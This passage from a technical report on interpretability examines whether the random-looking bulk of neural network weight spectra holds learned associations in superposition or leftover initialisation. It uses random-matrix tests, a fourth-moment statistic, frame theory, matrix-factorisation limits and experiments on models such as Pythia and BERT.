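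*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* proves that, under certain assumptions, random components that barely affect a network's outputs shrink to nothing if the network trains to convergence with weight decay. If a bulk persists, training may have stopped before convergence, random sampling of the training data may keep adding noise, or the bulk may do something useful.

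Even proof that a network needs its bulk would not rule out that the bulk is left over from initialisation. Staats and colleagues froze two layers of a classifier at their random initial values and trained the rest. Removing 80% of the frozen layers' total singular value then reduced accuracy from 46% to chance.

### Testing the learned change

The best way to distinguish the two explanations is to run the tests on δW = W − W₀ as well as on W. If the bulk is only leftover initialisation, it will disappear when W₀ is subtracted, and δW will consist of a few large components. If the network has spread what it learned over many directions, δW will also have a broad bulk.

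Subtracting W₀ also makes the tests more sensitive. Suppose W₀ is a 512 × 512 random matrix whose band ends at 2, and training adds a random-looking change a tenth as large plus one outer product of strength 0.8. The outer product is below the threshold of about 1, so it produces no spike in W. It does produce an obvious spike in δW, at 0.81, because the band there ends at 0.2.

Weight decay shrinks the initial weights W₀ during training, so subtracting all of W₀ from the trained weights W removes too much. If only 12% of W₀ remains in W, then W − W₀ contains −88% of W₀, and the test would mostly detect the noise that the subtraction was supposed to remove. It is better to subtract cW₀, with c chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. The same calculation measures how much of W is left over from initialization. With both matrices flattened into vectors, their squared cosine similarity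 is the share of W's total squared weight that W₀ accounts for, so a cosine of 0.9 would mean 81%. Two unrelated 1,024 × 1,024 random matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so even a faint trace of W₀ would be detectable.

Thamm and colleagues ran the uncorrected comparison only on a version of MLP512 trained in the "lazy" regime, where weights barely move from their initial values. Omitting the correction was fine because they had used no weight decay. To make training lazy, they multiplied the network's outputs by 5 and rescaled the loss, so that small changes in the weights had large effects. The lazy network reached 50.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 55.2% for normal training.

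The second layer of the lazy network passed every test. Its singular values followed an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur curve, its spacings fitted the Wigner surmise, and the Porter–Thomas p-values stayed around 0.5 across the whole spectrum. Yet when Thamm and colleagues replaced this layer's trained weights with its initial ones, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. About eight percentage points of accuracy depended on a change that none of the tests detected in W. Thamm and colleagues describe this as very little information for one layer, but it establishes the weak claim for a network trained on real images.

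Thamm and colleagues found that the change in the weights, δW = W − W₀, still had a bulk of singular values, so it was not simply low-rank. The spacings in the bulk looked random, as did most of the singular vectors. The vectors with the largest singular values deviated from randomness, as in a normally trained network, and the density of the singular values did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Thamm and colleagues interpret δW as a random bulk plus a low-rank part that holds the relevant information.

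This applies the original inference to the weight change δW, where the layer's initialisation can no longer support it. Some of the bulk in δW could be noise from the random order of the training images, but it could also be learned content that looks random. In each update to the second layer, every image contributes an outer product of an error vector and an activation vector. The activations have passed through the first layer's nearly random weights, and the errors have come back through the third layer's. The contributions could therefore point in fairly random directions even if all of them were useful.

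The deviations at the top may also have a mundane cause. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they all share a positive component. A singular vector close to that shared direction has mostly positive entries, so it would fail the Porter–Thomas test even if it carried little information about the classes.

Training the network twice from the same W₀, with the images in a different order each time, would help separate noise from content. Noise from image order should differ between the runs, while whatever is needed to fit the data should mostly reappear, at least in the lazy regime, where training is close to fitting a linear model.

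There is less evidence for transformers. Staats and colleagues had Pythia's initial weights, W₀, and compared the spectra of W at several points in training, but they did not test the difference W − W₀. Borodin and colleagues studied weight differences, but they started from an already trained model, so their δW covers only the later specialised training.

### Networks trained on random labels

A network trained on random labels would be a useful control. If we shuffle the labels of a training set, there is no general rule to learn, so the network can succeed only by memorising each image's label. Thamm and colleagues mention that networks can do this easily, but none of the experiments above included such a network.

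The simplest version would train two copies of MLP512 from the same W₀, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and the other on shuffled labels, to the same training accuracy. If a low-rank rule causes the outliers and memorised images add to the bulk, the shuffled network should have a larger share of the squared weight of δW in its bulk. But memorising usually takes more steps, which also add noise, so this version would need the repeated runs with a different image order too.

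Random labels drawn from ten classes might still produce a misleading result. The earlier Hebbian example with ten outputs has ten spikes whether or not the labels make sense. A deep network needs more than ten spikes to memorise 50,000 images, but some of its layers could develop ten strong outliers just because there are ten classes.

Giving every input its own random target would avoid this and would be closer to how a language model stores unrelated facts. In theory, a 512 × 512 linear layer can store about 13,800 input-target pairs, so an experimenter could train it on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs for the same number of steps. Leftover initialisation would contribute the same bulk in all three cases. If the bulk contains the associations, the part that training added should grow with the number of pairs and reappear when the training order changes.

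## Theory of detection: what the weight matrix alone can reveal

A Hebbian matrix approaches Gaussian noise as the number of associations per dimension grows, but at any finite number a small difference remains that a sensitive enough test can detect. Detecting this difference is much easier than recovering the features. Some matrices are clearly not noise but still don't contain enough information to work out the directions they were built from.

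### A fourth-moment test

A simple test uses R, the ratio used earlier to measure how uneven the toy models' spectra were. R is the normalised fourth moment of the singular values s, which is the mean of s⁴ divided by the square of the mean of s². The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes a square matrix, random directions, associations of equal strength, and no relation between an input's direction and its output's.

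For a d × d matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that each row has length about 1, R is about 2. The sum of s⁴ over the singular values s equals the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of rows, including each row with itself. The d pairs of a row with itself contribute about 1 each, and the d(d − 1) pairs of different rows contribute about 1/d each, so the total is about 2d.

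In a Hebbian matrix with p associations, the rows overlap a little more than chance alone would produce, because they share the same output directions. The chance overlaps again contribute 1 to R. The rest equals the value of R for the output dictionary, which is 1 + d/p for random directions. Therefore

R = 2 + d/p

The smallest detectable difference depends on how much R varies for noise. A Gaussian matrix has about d²/2 pairs of rows, and the squared overlap of each pair varies with a standard deviation of √2/d. These variations are uncorrelated, so R has a standard deviation of about 2/d. The Hebbian matrix's R is therefore d²/(2p) standard deviations above the mean for noise. Apart from a subtracted 1, R is the statistic that John's sphericity test uses to check whether data vary equally in all directions.

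With d = 1000 and p = 13,200, roughly the most associations the Hebbian rule can store without errors, R is 2.076, compared with 2 for noise. The standard deviation is 0.002, so the matrix is about 38 standard deviations from noise. Yet a plot of its singular values would still appear to fit the quarter-circle law very well. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.012, too small for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that treats the 1,000 singular values as independent to reject at the 5% level, which requires a gap above 0.043.

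The fourth-moment test does better because it accounts for how regularly the singular values of a random matrix are spaced. If 1,000 values were drawn independently from the quarter-circle law, R would vary by about 0.045, which is 22 times as much as it does for a random matrix, and an excess of 0.076 would be unremarkable.

The excess also remains detectable at any load where the lookup works. At load α = p log p / d², it is log p / (2α) standard deviations. For d = 1000, that is still about 11 at α = 1/2, the highest load any matrix can store in the limit. So for Hebbian matrices with random directions, the spectral claim is true in the limit, but the strong claim is false. This result may not apply to the best weights near capacity, which differ from the Hebbian matrix by a correction whose effect on R is unknown.

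If the associations supply a fraction f of the matrix's variance and independent Gaussian noise supplies the rest, the excess is multiplied by f². At f = 0.3, the excess falls from 38 standard deviations to about 3.4, and at f = 0.2 it falls to 1.5, which is too small to notice. Subtracting what remains of the initial weights before testing raises f, which is another reason to do it.

### Other causes of a high ratio

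A high R shows that a matrix isn't independent noise of equal variance, but R can be high in trained networks for many other reasons. The simplest is that some neurons have larger weights than others. If the rows of a noise matrix have unequal variances, R rises by the square of their relative spread. A relative spread of about 28% in variance, or about 14% in row length, raises R as much as the 13,200 associations do.

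Flipping the sign of each entry at random gives a better baseline here than shuffling all the entries, which evens out the rows. The flips preserve the size of every entry but destroy any learned arrangement. If R drops from 2.076 to about 2 after the flips, unequal rows didn't cause the excess.

A single spike can also raise R. At d = 1000, an outer product with 1% of the total squared weight raises R by 0.1, more than the 13,200 associations do. Trained layers often have several spikes at least that large, so a researcher would have to remove them first and compare the remainder with noise treated in the same way.

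Correlated noise is the hardest alternative to rule out. Noise from the random choice of training examples is made up of the network's own activations and errors, which vary more in some directions than in others. Sign flips would remove these correlations too, so they would be wrongly identified as learned structure in the comparison. For a Hebbian matrix with Gaussian input directions, no test can distinguish learned structure from correlated noise, because with the output directions fixed, the matrix has exactly the distribution of correlated Gaussian noise.

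### Unequal strengths and heavy tails

If the associations have different strengths aᵢ, the same formula for R holds with p replaced by the effective number of associations, p_eff = (Σaᵢ²)² / Σaᵢ⁴.

Suppose that aᵢ² is proportional to 1/i, so that an association's share of the squared weight falls with its rank, as a word's frequency does. With 13,200 associations, p_eff is only about 62. At d = 1000, R is then about 18 instead of 2, which is about 8,100 standard deviations from noise. Roughly a hundred associations are each strong enough to produce a spike, but that is too many for the spikes to stay separate, so they form a tail.

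The largest singular values are close to the largest feature strengths, so the strengths determine the tail's shape. When aᵢ² is proportional to 1/i, the number of squared singular values above x is roughly proportional to 1/x, and their density falls as 1/x². More generally, if aᵢ² is proportional to i⁻ᵇ, the density falls with exponent 1 + 1/b. A heavy tail can therefore arise from random feature directions with no geometric structure. Its exponent depends on how quickly the strengths fall off, not on which features are related.

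A histogram of the entries would show almost none of this. Each entry is a sum of thousands of small products, and its excess kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness, is about 6/p_eff. For the unequal strengths, the excess kurtosis is 0.1, so the entries look almost Gaussian although the spectrum does not. With equal strengths it is 0.0005, which is too small to detect in a million entries because the kurtosis of that many Gaussian entries varies by about 0.005 by chance.

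Heavy tails can also arise without useful learning. Independent entries with a heavy-tailed distribution produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, which is easy to recognise because it would remain after shuffling the entries. The tail can also come from the data, which is harder to rule out. If the variance of the activations falls off as a power law across directions, gradient noise built from those activations can also have a power-law spectrum, even in a network that has learned nothing useful.

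### Spectra flatter than random

Regular feature directions lower R. If R_U and R_V are the ratios for the input and output dictionaries, and the two dictionaries are randomly oriented relative to each other, then for equal strengths and a large matrix

R = R_U + R_V − d/p

Random directions have a ratio of 1 + d/p, and tight frames have a ratio of 1. The table shows the results for d = 1000 and, where it applies, p = 13,200.

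| Square matrix | R | Standard deviations from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian entries | 2 | 0 |
| Hebbian, random inputs and outputs | 2 + d/p | +38 |
| Hebbian, Gaussian inputs, tight-frame outputs | 2 | 0 |
| Hebbian, two independent tight frames | 2 − d/p | −38 |
| Hebbian, random directions, aᵢ² proportional to 1/i | about 18 | about +8,100 |
| Noise with row variances that differ by 28% | 2.076 | +38 |

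When the outputs form a tight frame and the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors, W matches noise exactly. Its columns are independent Gaussian vectors, and each column has the same variance in every direction because the outputs cover every dimension equally. The entries of W are therefore independent Gaussians of equal variance.

This matrix stores 13,200 associations in 1,000 dimensions and retrieves them about as well as the ordinary Hebbian matrix, but no test that uses only W can detect any of them. Unlike the copy of a random teacher, it is in superposition, so it establishes the strong claim for a matrix in superposition. It also shows that making one dictionary more regular can make the connection matrix look more random.

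Regularity in a dictionary matrix is easier to detect than the small differences in overlap suggest. For a d × n noise matrix, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 2/n. A tight frame's ratio is lower by d/n, which puts it d/2 standard deviations below noise, regardless of the number of features. For the smallest GPT-2 model, that would be 384 standard deviations, even though the mean squared overlaps differ by only 1.5%. In practice, token vectors of unequal length and a direction shared by all of them would raise the ratio by far more than regular packing could lower it.

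A layer may use only some of the features in a regular arrangement, and the spectrum is then no longer flat. Haikin, Zamir and Gavish (2017), in *Random Subsets of Structured Deterministic Frames have MANOVA Spectra*, took arrangements of n unit vectors in d dimensions, picked k of the vectors at random, and computed the eigenvalues of their table of overlaps. They tested seven deterministic constructions, all of them tight frames and four of them equiangular. In each case they couldn't distinguish the results from the MANOVA ensemble, a family of random matrices named after the multivariate analysis of variance. With β = k/d (at most 1) and γ = d/n, the eigenvalues x follow the density

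f(x) = √((x − r₋)(r₊ − x)) / (2πβx(1 − γx))

between the edges

r± = (√(β(1 − γ)) ± √(1 − βγ))²

with an additional point at 1/γ if k + d is greater than n. The band is narrower than the Marchenko–Pastur band for the same k and d. Haikin and colleagues plot the case β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, for which the MANOVA band runs from 0.02 to 1.98 and the Marchenko–Pastur band from 0.01 to 3.59.

As γ approaches zero, the two laws become the same, so the signature fades as the arrangement becomes more crowded. For 512 features taken from a tight frame of 4,096 in 512 dimensions, the band ends at 3.5 instead of 4, and R is 1.875, 32 standard deviations below its value for noise. If the full frame has 51,200 features, R is 1.99, only 2.6 standard deviations below. After rescaling, the same law with β = 1 and γ = d/p also describes the squared singular values of a connection matrix between two independent,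 randomly rotated tight frames.

The evidence for the MANOVA law is partly numerical. The survey *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (Haikin, Gavish and colleagues, 2021) reports that the proof for equiangular tight frames is complete only when there are exactly twice as many vectors as dimensions. For other ratios, it checks that the first ten moments agree. It also proves that, among all sets of unit vectors, tight frames have the smallest average spread of eigenvalues in random subsets. A subset whose spectrum is much narrower than the MANOVA law predicts is therefore unlikely to have been selected at random from a regular frame.

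Initialisation can also produce a flat spectrum. Some networks start from random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal. The spectrum of a block cut from a large orthogonal matrix follows the MANOVA law. An untrained attention head could therefore appear to contain a regular arrangement of features.

The optimiser is another possible cause. Muon, which many developers use for large language models, replaces each update UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, whose singular values are all equal. A single update of this kind to a matrix of zeros would give a flat spectrum, but a sum of such updates need not have one. If T updates were independent random orthogonal matrices, R for their sum would be 2 − 1/T. After 13 updates the deficit would match that of two tight frames with 13 associations per dimension, and after 1,000 it would be too small to detect. Real updates are correlated,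 so the effect may last longer, and measuring it would require training the same network with and without Muon.

Muon probably also affects the relative strengths of features. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di et al., 2026) analyses a simple attention model that has to combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital". With S subjects and R relations, ordinary gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, while Muon learns both in a similar time. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the measured ratio of subject to relation learning time was about 2 for gradient descent and close to 1 for Muon.

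Li and colleagues study learning times rather than spectra, but more balanced learning should make the stored associations more even in strength. That would raise the effective number of associations, shorten the spectrum's tail and move more of the learned content into the bulk. A matrix trained with Muon might therefore look more like noise than one trained with gradient descent, even if both stored the same facts.

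### Features that the matrix doesn't determine

Detecting structure means showing that W isn't noise. To describe what the layer does, an interpretability researcher would also need to identify the features by recovering the directions uᵢ and vᵢ. Recovering them from a connection matrix may be impossible even without noise.

With the output directions as the columns of V and the input directions as the columns of U, W = VUᵀ. For any p × p rotation O,

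(VO)(UO)ᵀ = VOOᵀUᵀ = VUᵀ

Each column of VO and UO is a mixture of the original features, but the mixtures produce the same W. If the entries of U and V are independent Gaussians, the mixtures are also statistically identical to the originals. Then even someone with a perfect copy of W has no reason to prefer the true features to any rotation of them. Requiring every direction to have length 1 hardly helps, because with 13,200 associations it adds only 26,400 constraints, while a rotation has about 87 million free parameters.

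Pourkamali and Macris (2023) point out in *Bayesian Extensive-Rank Matrix Factorization with Rotational Invariant Priors* that if the factors U and V both have rotation-invariant distributions, then −U and −V are equally likely and give the same product. The estimate of each factor with the smallest average squared error is therefore zero, however clean the data. It is still possible to estimate the product, an easier task that they call denoising, as distinct from factorisation, which is estimating the factors themselves. They make factorisation possible by requiring one factor to be a symmetric matrix whose distribution changes when its sign is reversed, a condition that a feature dictionary would not normally satisfy.

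Non-Gaussian directions remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose every entry of U and V is ±1, up to scale. A rotation almost always turns these entries into other numbers, so someone who knows they should be ±1 can reject it. The remaining changes, such as reordering the features or flipping the signs of both directions in a pair, are harmless.

The matrix may still contain too little information to determine the feature directions. With d = 1000 and p = 13,200, specifying all the directions takes 2dp = 26.4 million bits. Each entry of W is, again apart from scale, a sum of 13,200 terms of ±1 and carries at most about 7.9 bits, so the million entries together hold at most about 7.9 million. Even with an exact copy of W and unlimited computing power, at least 18 million bits about the directions would remain unknown. The order and signs of the features account for fewer than 200,000 of those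 bits.

For the same numbers, the fourth-moment test detects the associations at 38 standard deviations. With three associations per dimension, specifying the directions takes 6.0 million bits and W can hold up to 6.8 million, so this argument no longer rules out identifying them. Finding them might still take an impractical amount of computation.

### When the features can be recovered

Statistical physicists have studied a closely related problem in detail. In the model used by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, the researcher sees

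Y = √(λ/N) XXᵀ + Z

The matrix X has N rows and M columns, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and Z is symmetric Gaussian noise. If the entries of X are ±1, XXᵀ is, up to scale, the matrix of a Hopfield network with M patterns. The number λ measures signal strength. We assume the researcher knows λ and how the entries of X were generated.

A natural way to estimate XXᵀ is to keep the eigenvectors of Y and shrink its eigenvalues optimally. This rotation-invariant estimator uses the expected spectrum of XXᵀ but no other information about its entries. If the entries of X are Gaussian, no method does better. Semerjian had conjectured that the same holds for any distribution of independent entries with the same mean and variance.

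Barbier and colleagues found that the conjecture appears to hold for weak signals and fails for strong ones. In their simulations with ±1 entries and half as many patterns as dimensions, the best achievable error at low λ matched the rotation-invariant estimator's, so knowing that the entries were ±1 gave no advantage. Above a certain λ, the best achievable error dropped suddenly and then decreased exponentially with signal strength, while the rotation-invariant estimator's error decreased much more slowly.

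They call this the denoising–factorisation transition because the individual patterns also become recoverable there. Below it, each column of a typical matrix consistent with the data overlaps slightly with all the true patterns. The data determine the patterns only up to an unknown rotation, as if X were Gaussian. Above it, each column matches one true pattern, up to order and sign.

When there are half as many patterns as dimensions, the predicted transition for large matrices is at λ ≈ 9.1. At that point, the signal contributes about 4.5 times as much variance to each entry of Y as the noise does, or 82% of the total. A λ much too small to recover any single pattern can still reveal that some structure is present. In this model, any positive λ changes the overall shape of the spectrum when the number of patterns is proportional to N, and the change is detectable if the matrix is large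 enough.

Recovery above the transition also seems computationally hard. Barbier and colleagues ran a standard Monte Carlo search for 28 patterns in 40 dimensions. From a random start, a single run did worse than the rotation-invariant estimator when λ exceeded about 7.5, and averaging 32 runs only matched the estimator. The search did better when it started from the true answer, which a researcher would not have. The simulations that located the transition used a sampling method that needs more computation and is practical only for small systems.

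Only part of this picture is proved. The data can provide at most one bit of information per entry about a matrix of ±1 entries. For Gaussian entries the information grows without limit as λ increases, so the two cases must eventually differ. This argument works for any distribution with finitely many values, but it gives only an upper limit on where the transition occurs. Theory and simulations with N up to 60 support the conjectures that the two cases agree exactly before the transition and that there is only one transition. Whether a transition exists for continuous non-Gaussian entries is unknown.

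The results also don't cover superposition directly. The simulations had at most 0.7 patterns per dimension, while superposition requires more than one, and each pattern was associated only with itself. But a Hopfield network fails above about 0.138 patterns per dimension, and even at 0.5 or 0.7, the coupling matrix determines nearly all the patterns if the signal is strong enough. The matrix can therefore contain enough information to identify memories that the network can't retrieve.

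Whether trained features are non-Gaussian enough for this to matter depends partly on the optimiser. Li and colleagues show that, for gradient descent and Muon in the continuous-time limit, rotating the embeddings rotates the whole training trajectory, so neither optimiser can create a preference for particular axes unless the embeddings or initial weights already have one. With an idealised version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the axes in which the embeddings were expressed determined whether the model learned subjects and relations at the same rate, relations first, or subjects first. Adam could therefore give the learned directions visibly non-Gaussian entries, which a factorisation method could use.

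Some non-Gaussian structure can be recovered efficiently. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that separates a rotation-invariant matrix from a matrix with independent non-Gaussian entries, given only their sum. The algorithm alternates between shrinking singular values and correcting individual entries. In a test on 2,000 × 2,000 matrices, the rotation-invariant matrix had rank 600, and 85% of the other matrix's entries were zero. The errors closely followed the theoretical predictions, and the method succeeded over a wider range of ranks and sparsities than three existing algorithms.

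A researcher could use this approach to look for a sparse set of unusual weights on top of a random-looking background. It would not split the background into features, and it requires the background to have limited rank. For a d × d matrix whose background has rank γd and whose sparse part has a fraction ρ of non-zero entries, recovery is possible only if 2γ − γ² + ρ < 1. As γ approaches 1, recovery becomes impossible for any fixed positive ρ. A connection matrix with many more associations than dimensions normally has full rank, so the method does not work on it.

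## Evidence from activations and known features

Rotating a weight matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so a test based on them gives the same result whichever directions the rest of the network uses. Activations and known feature directions supply this missing information, so they can reveal associations in a matrix that passes every random-matrix test. But badly chosen directions can also make a noise matrix appear to contain associations.

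### Scoring a known association

Take the Hebbian matrix with d = 1000 and p = 13,200 associations. The score for an input direction uᵢ and an output direction vⱼ is

vⱼᵀWuᵢ = Σₖ (vⱼ·vₖ)(uₖ·uᵢ)

If the matrix stores this pair, one term of the sum equals 1. The other 13,199 terms are products of two small overlaps with random signs, and their sum is typically about √p/d in size, or 0.115. A Gaussian matrix with the same total squared weight would give the pair a score of 0 ± 0.115, so a single stored pair typically scores 8.7 standard deviations above noise.

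Knowing more pairs makes the test much stronger. The average score of m stored pairs is d√(m/p) standard deviations above noise, or 1,000 when all the pairs are known, compared with 38 for the fourth-moment test, which uses only the matrix. Noise also weakens the score less. If the associations supply only 20% of the matrix's variance, the fourth-moment excess falls to 1.5 standard deviations, but one known pair still gives 3.9 and a hundred give 39.

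The score works even on the matrix with Gaussian inputs and tight-frame outputs, which is statistically identical to noise. Randomly rotating that matrix without changing the embeddings would preserve its singular values but lower the stored pairs' scores to the noise level.

A researcher who knows the directions but not the pairings can try all 174 million combinations. The largest score among the unstored pairs would be around 0.7, and more than 99% of the stored pairs would score higher. This search requires accurate directions. If each estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, a stored pair scores only 0.64. That is still strong evidence that a pair chosen in advance is stored, but it is below the largest score expected from unstored pairs in the full search.

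### Singular vectors and activation covariance

Feature directions are usually unknown, but activations are easy to collect. Staats and colleagues ran text through BERT, Pythia and Llama, computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs, and found its eigenvectors fⱼ, the perpendicular directions that describe how the activations vary. For each right singular vector b of the weight matrix, they then calculated the largest overlap with any of these eigenvectors:

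O = maxⱼ (b·fⱼ)

They compared singular vectors outside the Marchenko–Pastur band with those inside it, and the trained model with the model at initialisation. They gave no figure for random vectors, but in BERT's 768 dimensions the largest of 768 random overlaps is typically about 0.12. In the up-projection matrix of BERT's tenth block, the overlap O exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably inside the band. Pythia's attention-output matrix in the same block had no outliers and negligible overlap. The abstract of the published version reports considerable overlap wherever the spectrum violates the random-matrix prediction.

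A large overlap is good evidence that training shaped a singular vector, but weaker evidence that the vector carries useful content. Gradient noise also tends to lie in directions where the activations vary most, so a few such directions could produce both the spikes and the overlap.

A small overlap is even harder to interpret. In the Hebbian matrix, if all the input features are equally common, the activation covariance is proportional to UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the input directions. This covariance is nearly the same in every direction when there are many features per dimension. Pairing the inputs with random outputs adds much larger irregularities to WᵀW, and these largely determine W's right singular vectors. For most of these vectors, the largest overlap should be only slightly above the random level, even though every input direction is part of a stored association. Leftover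 noise should produce the result found for the attention-output matrix, but so should a matrix filled with equally strong associations.

The training history makes it less likely that the attention-output matrix never learned. After the first 1,000 updates, the directions with large singular values overlapped with the activation covariance in every type of matrix in Pythia's tenth block. The attention-output matrix later lost this overlap, which Staats and colleagues interpret as information moving elsewhere. In block 15, the largest singular values of the attention-output matrix still showed a signal at the end of training.

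Staats and colleagues also tested which parts of the spectrum Pythia needs. They removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The largest singular values mattered most. In the up- and down-projection matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. But in the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also mattered, including many inside the band. The model therefore uses the bulk of those matrices, though a network can also come to depend on leftover initialisation.

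Removing small singular values from a model after fine-tuning degrades it. But when Staats and colleagues removed them from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions, the final accuracy hardly changed. Fine-tuning apparently doesn't need the corresponding directions, but uses them if they are available.

### When singular vectors align with features

Some interpretability researchers treat the singular vectors of attention heads as candidate features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when this is justified. An attention head scores a query token r against a key token s by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so they could observe both the features and the singular vectors. They trained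 the network to reconstruct its inputs while the head learned to attend to tokens containing particular pairs of features.

With 20 features in ten dimensions and one pair that mattered to the head, Ω developed a single large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that mattered, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, in order of importance. The 40 features in these pairs also became orthogonal to the rest, which reduced interference.

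Franco and colleagues prove alignment for a single pair (x₁, y₁). If X contains all the query features and Y all the key features as columns, the best Ω is proportional to

((XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁)((YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

If both sets of features are tight frames, the inverses only change the scale, so the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from the directions where features are concentrated.

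A second theorem limits this lean when the features are nearly evenly spread. Its measure of unevenness, E, is the largest relative deviation of an eigenvalue of XXᵀ or YYᵀ from the mean. If E is the same on both sides, the limit is useful only when E is below about 0.11. A random dictionary would need more than 330 features per dimension to get E that low. Franco and colleagues estimated E for the smallest GPT-2 model from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. E ranged from 10 to 55 across layers, while a random dictionary of the same size would have an E of about 0.4. A single direction therefore held between 1.4% and 7.3% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.13% if the features were evenly spread.

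Features can still align with singular vectors when the theorem fails. In a version of the toy model with fixed features, Franco and colleagues stretched the features along one random direction until they were about as uneven as GPT-2's. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. But the features that mattered to the head were orthogonal before the stretching, so the experiment tested one kind of unevenness without the overlaps that make superposition difficult.

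Heavy superposition causes two other problems. The first arises from equal strengths, even if the features are orthogonal. For two pairs of equal strength,

x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ = ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)ᵀ

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions once the vectors have unit length, so the matrix alone can't be used to distinguish the features from their mixtures. Every experiment in the paper with several pairs avoids this problem by using a different target strength for each pair, but the Hebbian matrices that look most like noise have equal strengths.

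The second problem is lack of space. An attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so at most 64 pairs can each have their own singular vectors. If each of the 12 heads in a layer also had 64 features of its own on both the query and the key side, the layer would need 1,536 orthogonal directions in a space of 768. In toy heads with five dimensions and up to ten pairs, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value, so the head could no longer tell them apart. In these heads, superposition is concentrated at the bottom of the spectrum, and most singular vectors remain interpretable.

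Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. They write a head's score as a sum over singular vectors:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ(r·aₖ)(bₖ·s)

Here σₖ is a singular value, and aₖ and bₖ are its left and right singular vectors. If features align with singular vectors and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate. Because a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, the researchers subtract the average score of the other keys before splitting the result into terms.

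Franco and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on a sentence in which Simon decides to give a basketball to someone, and the correct continuation is "Andrew". In the heads that earlier work had linked to this task, the sums generally became sparser during training, and the largest terms often came from small singular values. The gain in sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. This control makes the result much more convincing because it shows that the sparsity depends on the vectors' directions and not just on a few large singular values.

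They also report that one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's preference, but this is weaker evidence. The count is the number of largest positive terms needed to reach the total, in which many positive and negative terms cancel. If a head's 64 terms were products of independent Gaussian numbers, about three would often be enough.

A head that stores many associations of equal strength would fail the sparsity test. In the Hebbian example with 1,000 dimensions, a stored pair's score of 1 is the sum of 1,000 terms that average 0.001 and vary by about 0.004, so the association is detectable in the sum but not in any single term. The sparse heads in Pythia are good evidence against this kind of storage in those heads on that sentence. But the heads tested were chosen for having a recognisable role in a simple task, and some were much less sparse than others.

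### Where each feature sits in the spectrum

With known features, one can measure partial alignment too. For a dictionary matrix W with columns wᵢ, Ivanov and colleagues define

pᵢₑ = ‖Pₑwᵢ‖² / ‖wᵢ‖²

where Pₑ projects onto the eigenspace of WWᵀ with eigenvalue λₑ. This is the share of feature i's squared length that lies in that eigenspace, and a feature's shares add up to 1. Ivanov and colleagues call the resulting distribution over eigenvalues the feature's spectral measure.

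Two matrices with the same spectrum can have different spectral measures. Suppose one dictionary has two orthogonal features with squared lengths 1.5 and 0.5, and another has two unit-length features with an overlap of 0.5. Both dictionaries have eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. In the first, each feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. In the second, each feature has 75% of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 1.5 and 25% in the other.

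The spectral measure also determines how much of a dimension each feature gets. Ivanov and colleagues show that

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σₑ pᵢₑλₑ

so Dᵢ is the feature's squared length divided by the average eigenvalue it encounters. It equals 1 for both features in the first dictionary and 0.8 for both in the second, which correctly indicates that only the second pair interferes.

The measure can be sensitive to small perturbations. In a tight frame, every feature lies entirely within the single eigenspace, but a tiny perturbation can split that eigenspace into many and make the features look as widely spread as those of a random dictionary. For trained weights, grouping nearby eigenvalues before applying the measure would be safer.

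The measure requires feature directions as well as a matrix. The columns of a dictionary matrix are feature directions, but the columns of a connection matrix usually correspond to neurons, so applying the formula to them would show where the neurons lie in the spectrum. To locate features, a researcher would have to identify their input or output directions separately and project them onto the matrix's singular vectors.

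### Real weights and interference weights

Much of the noise remains even when every feature is known. A researcher who has the input directions U and output directions V can calculate VᵀWU, a table of the effective connections between all pairs of features. In the Hebbian example, this table has 174 million entries, of which 13,200 are stored associations. The rest come from overlaps and together have about 200 times as much squared weight as the stored associations. The table can't be much less noisy, because its rank is at most 1,000, while a table with only the stored associations would have rank 13,200.

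Olah and colleagues call such by-products interference weights and offer two ways to separate them from real ones. The first is to compare the observed connections with those of an imagined larger network, trained to minimise the loss, in which each feature has its own dimension. The difference is interference. The second is to remove one connection at a time and see whether the loss rises. The two methods can disagree because the larger network might learn useful connections that the compressed one never represented.

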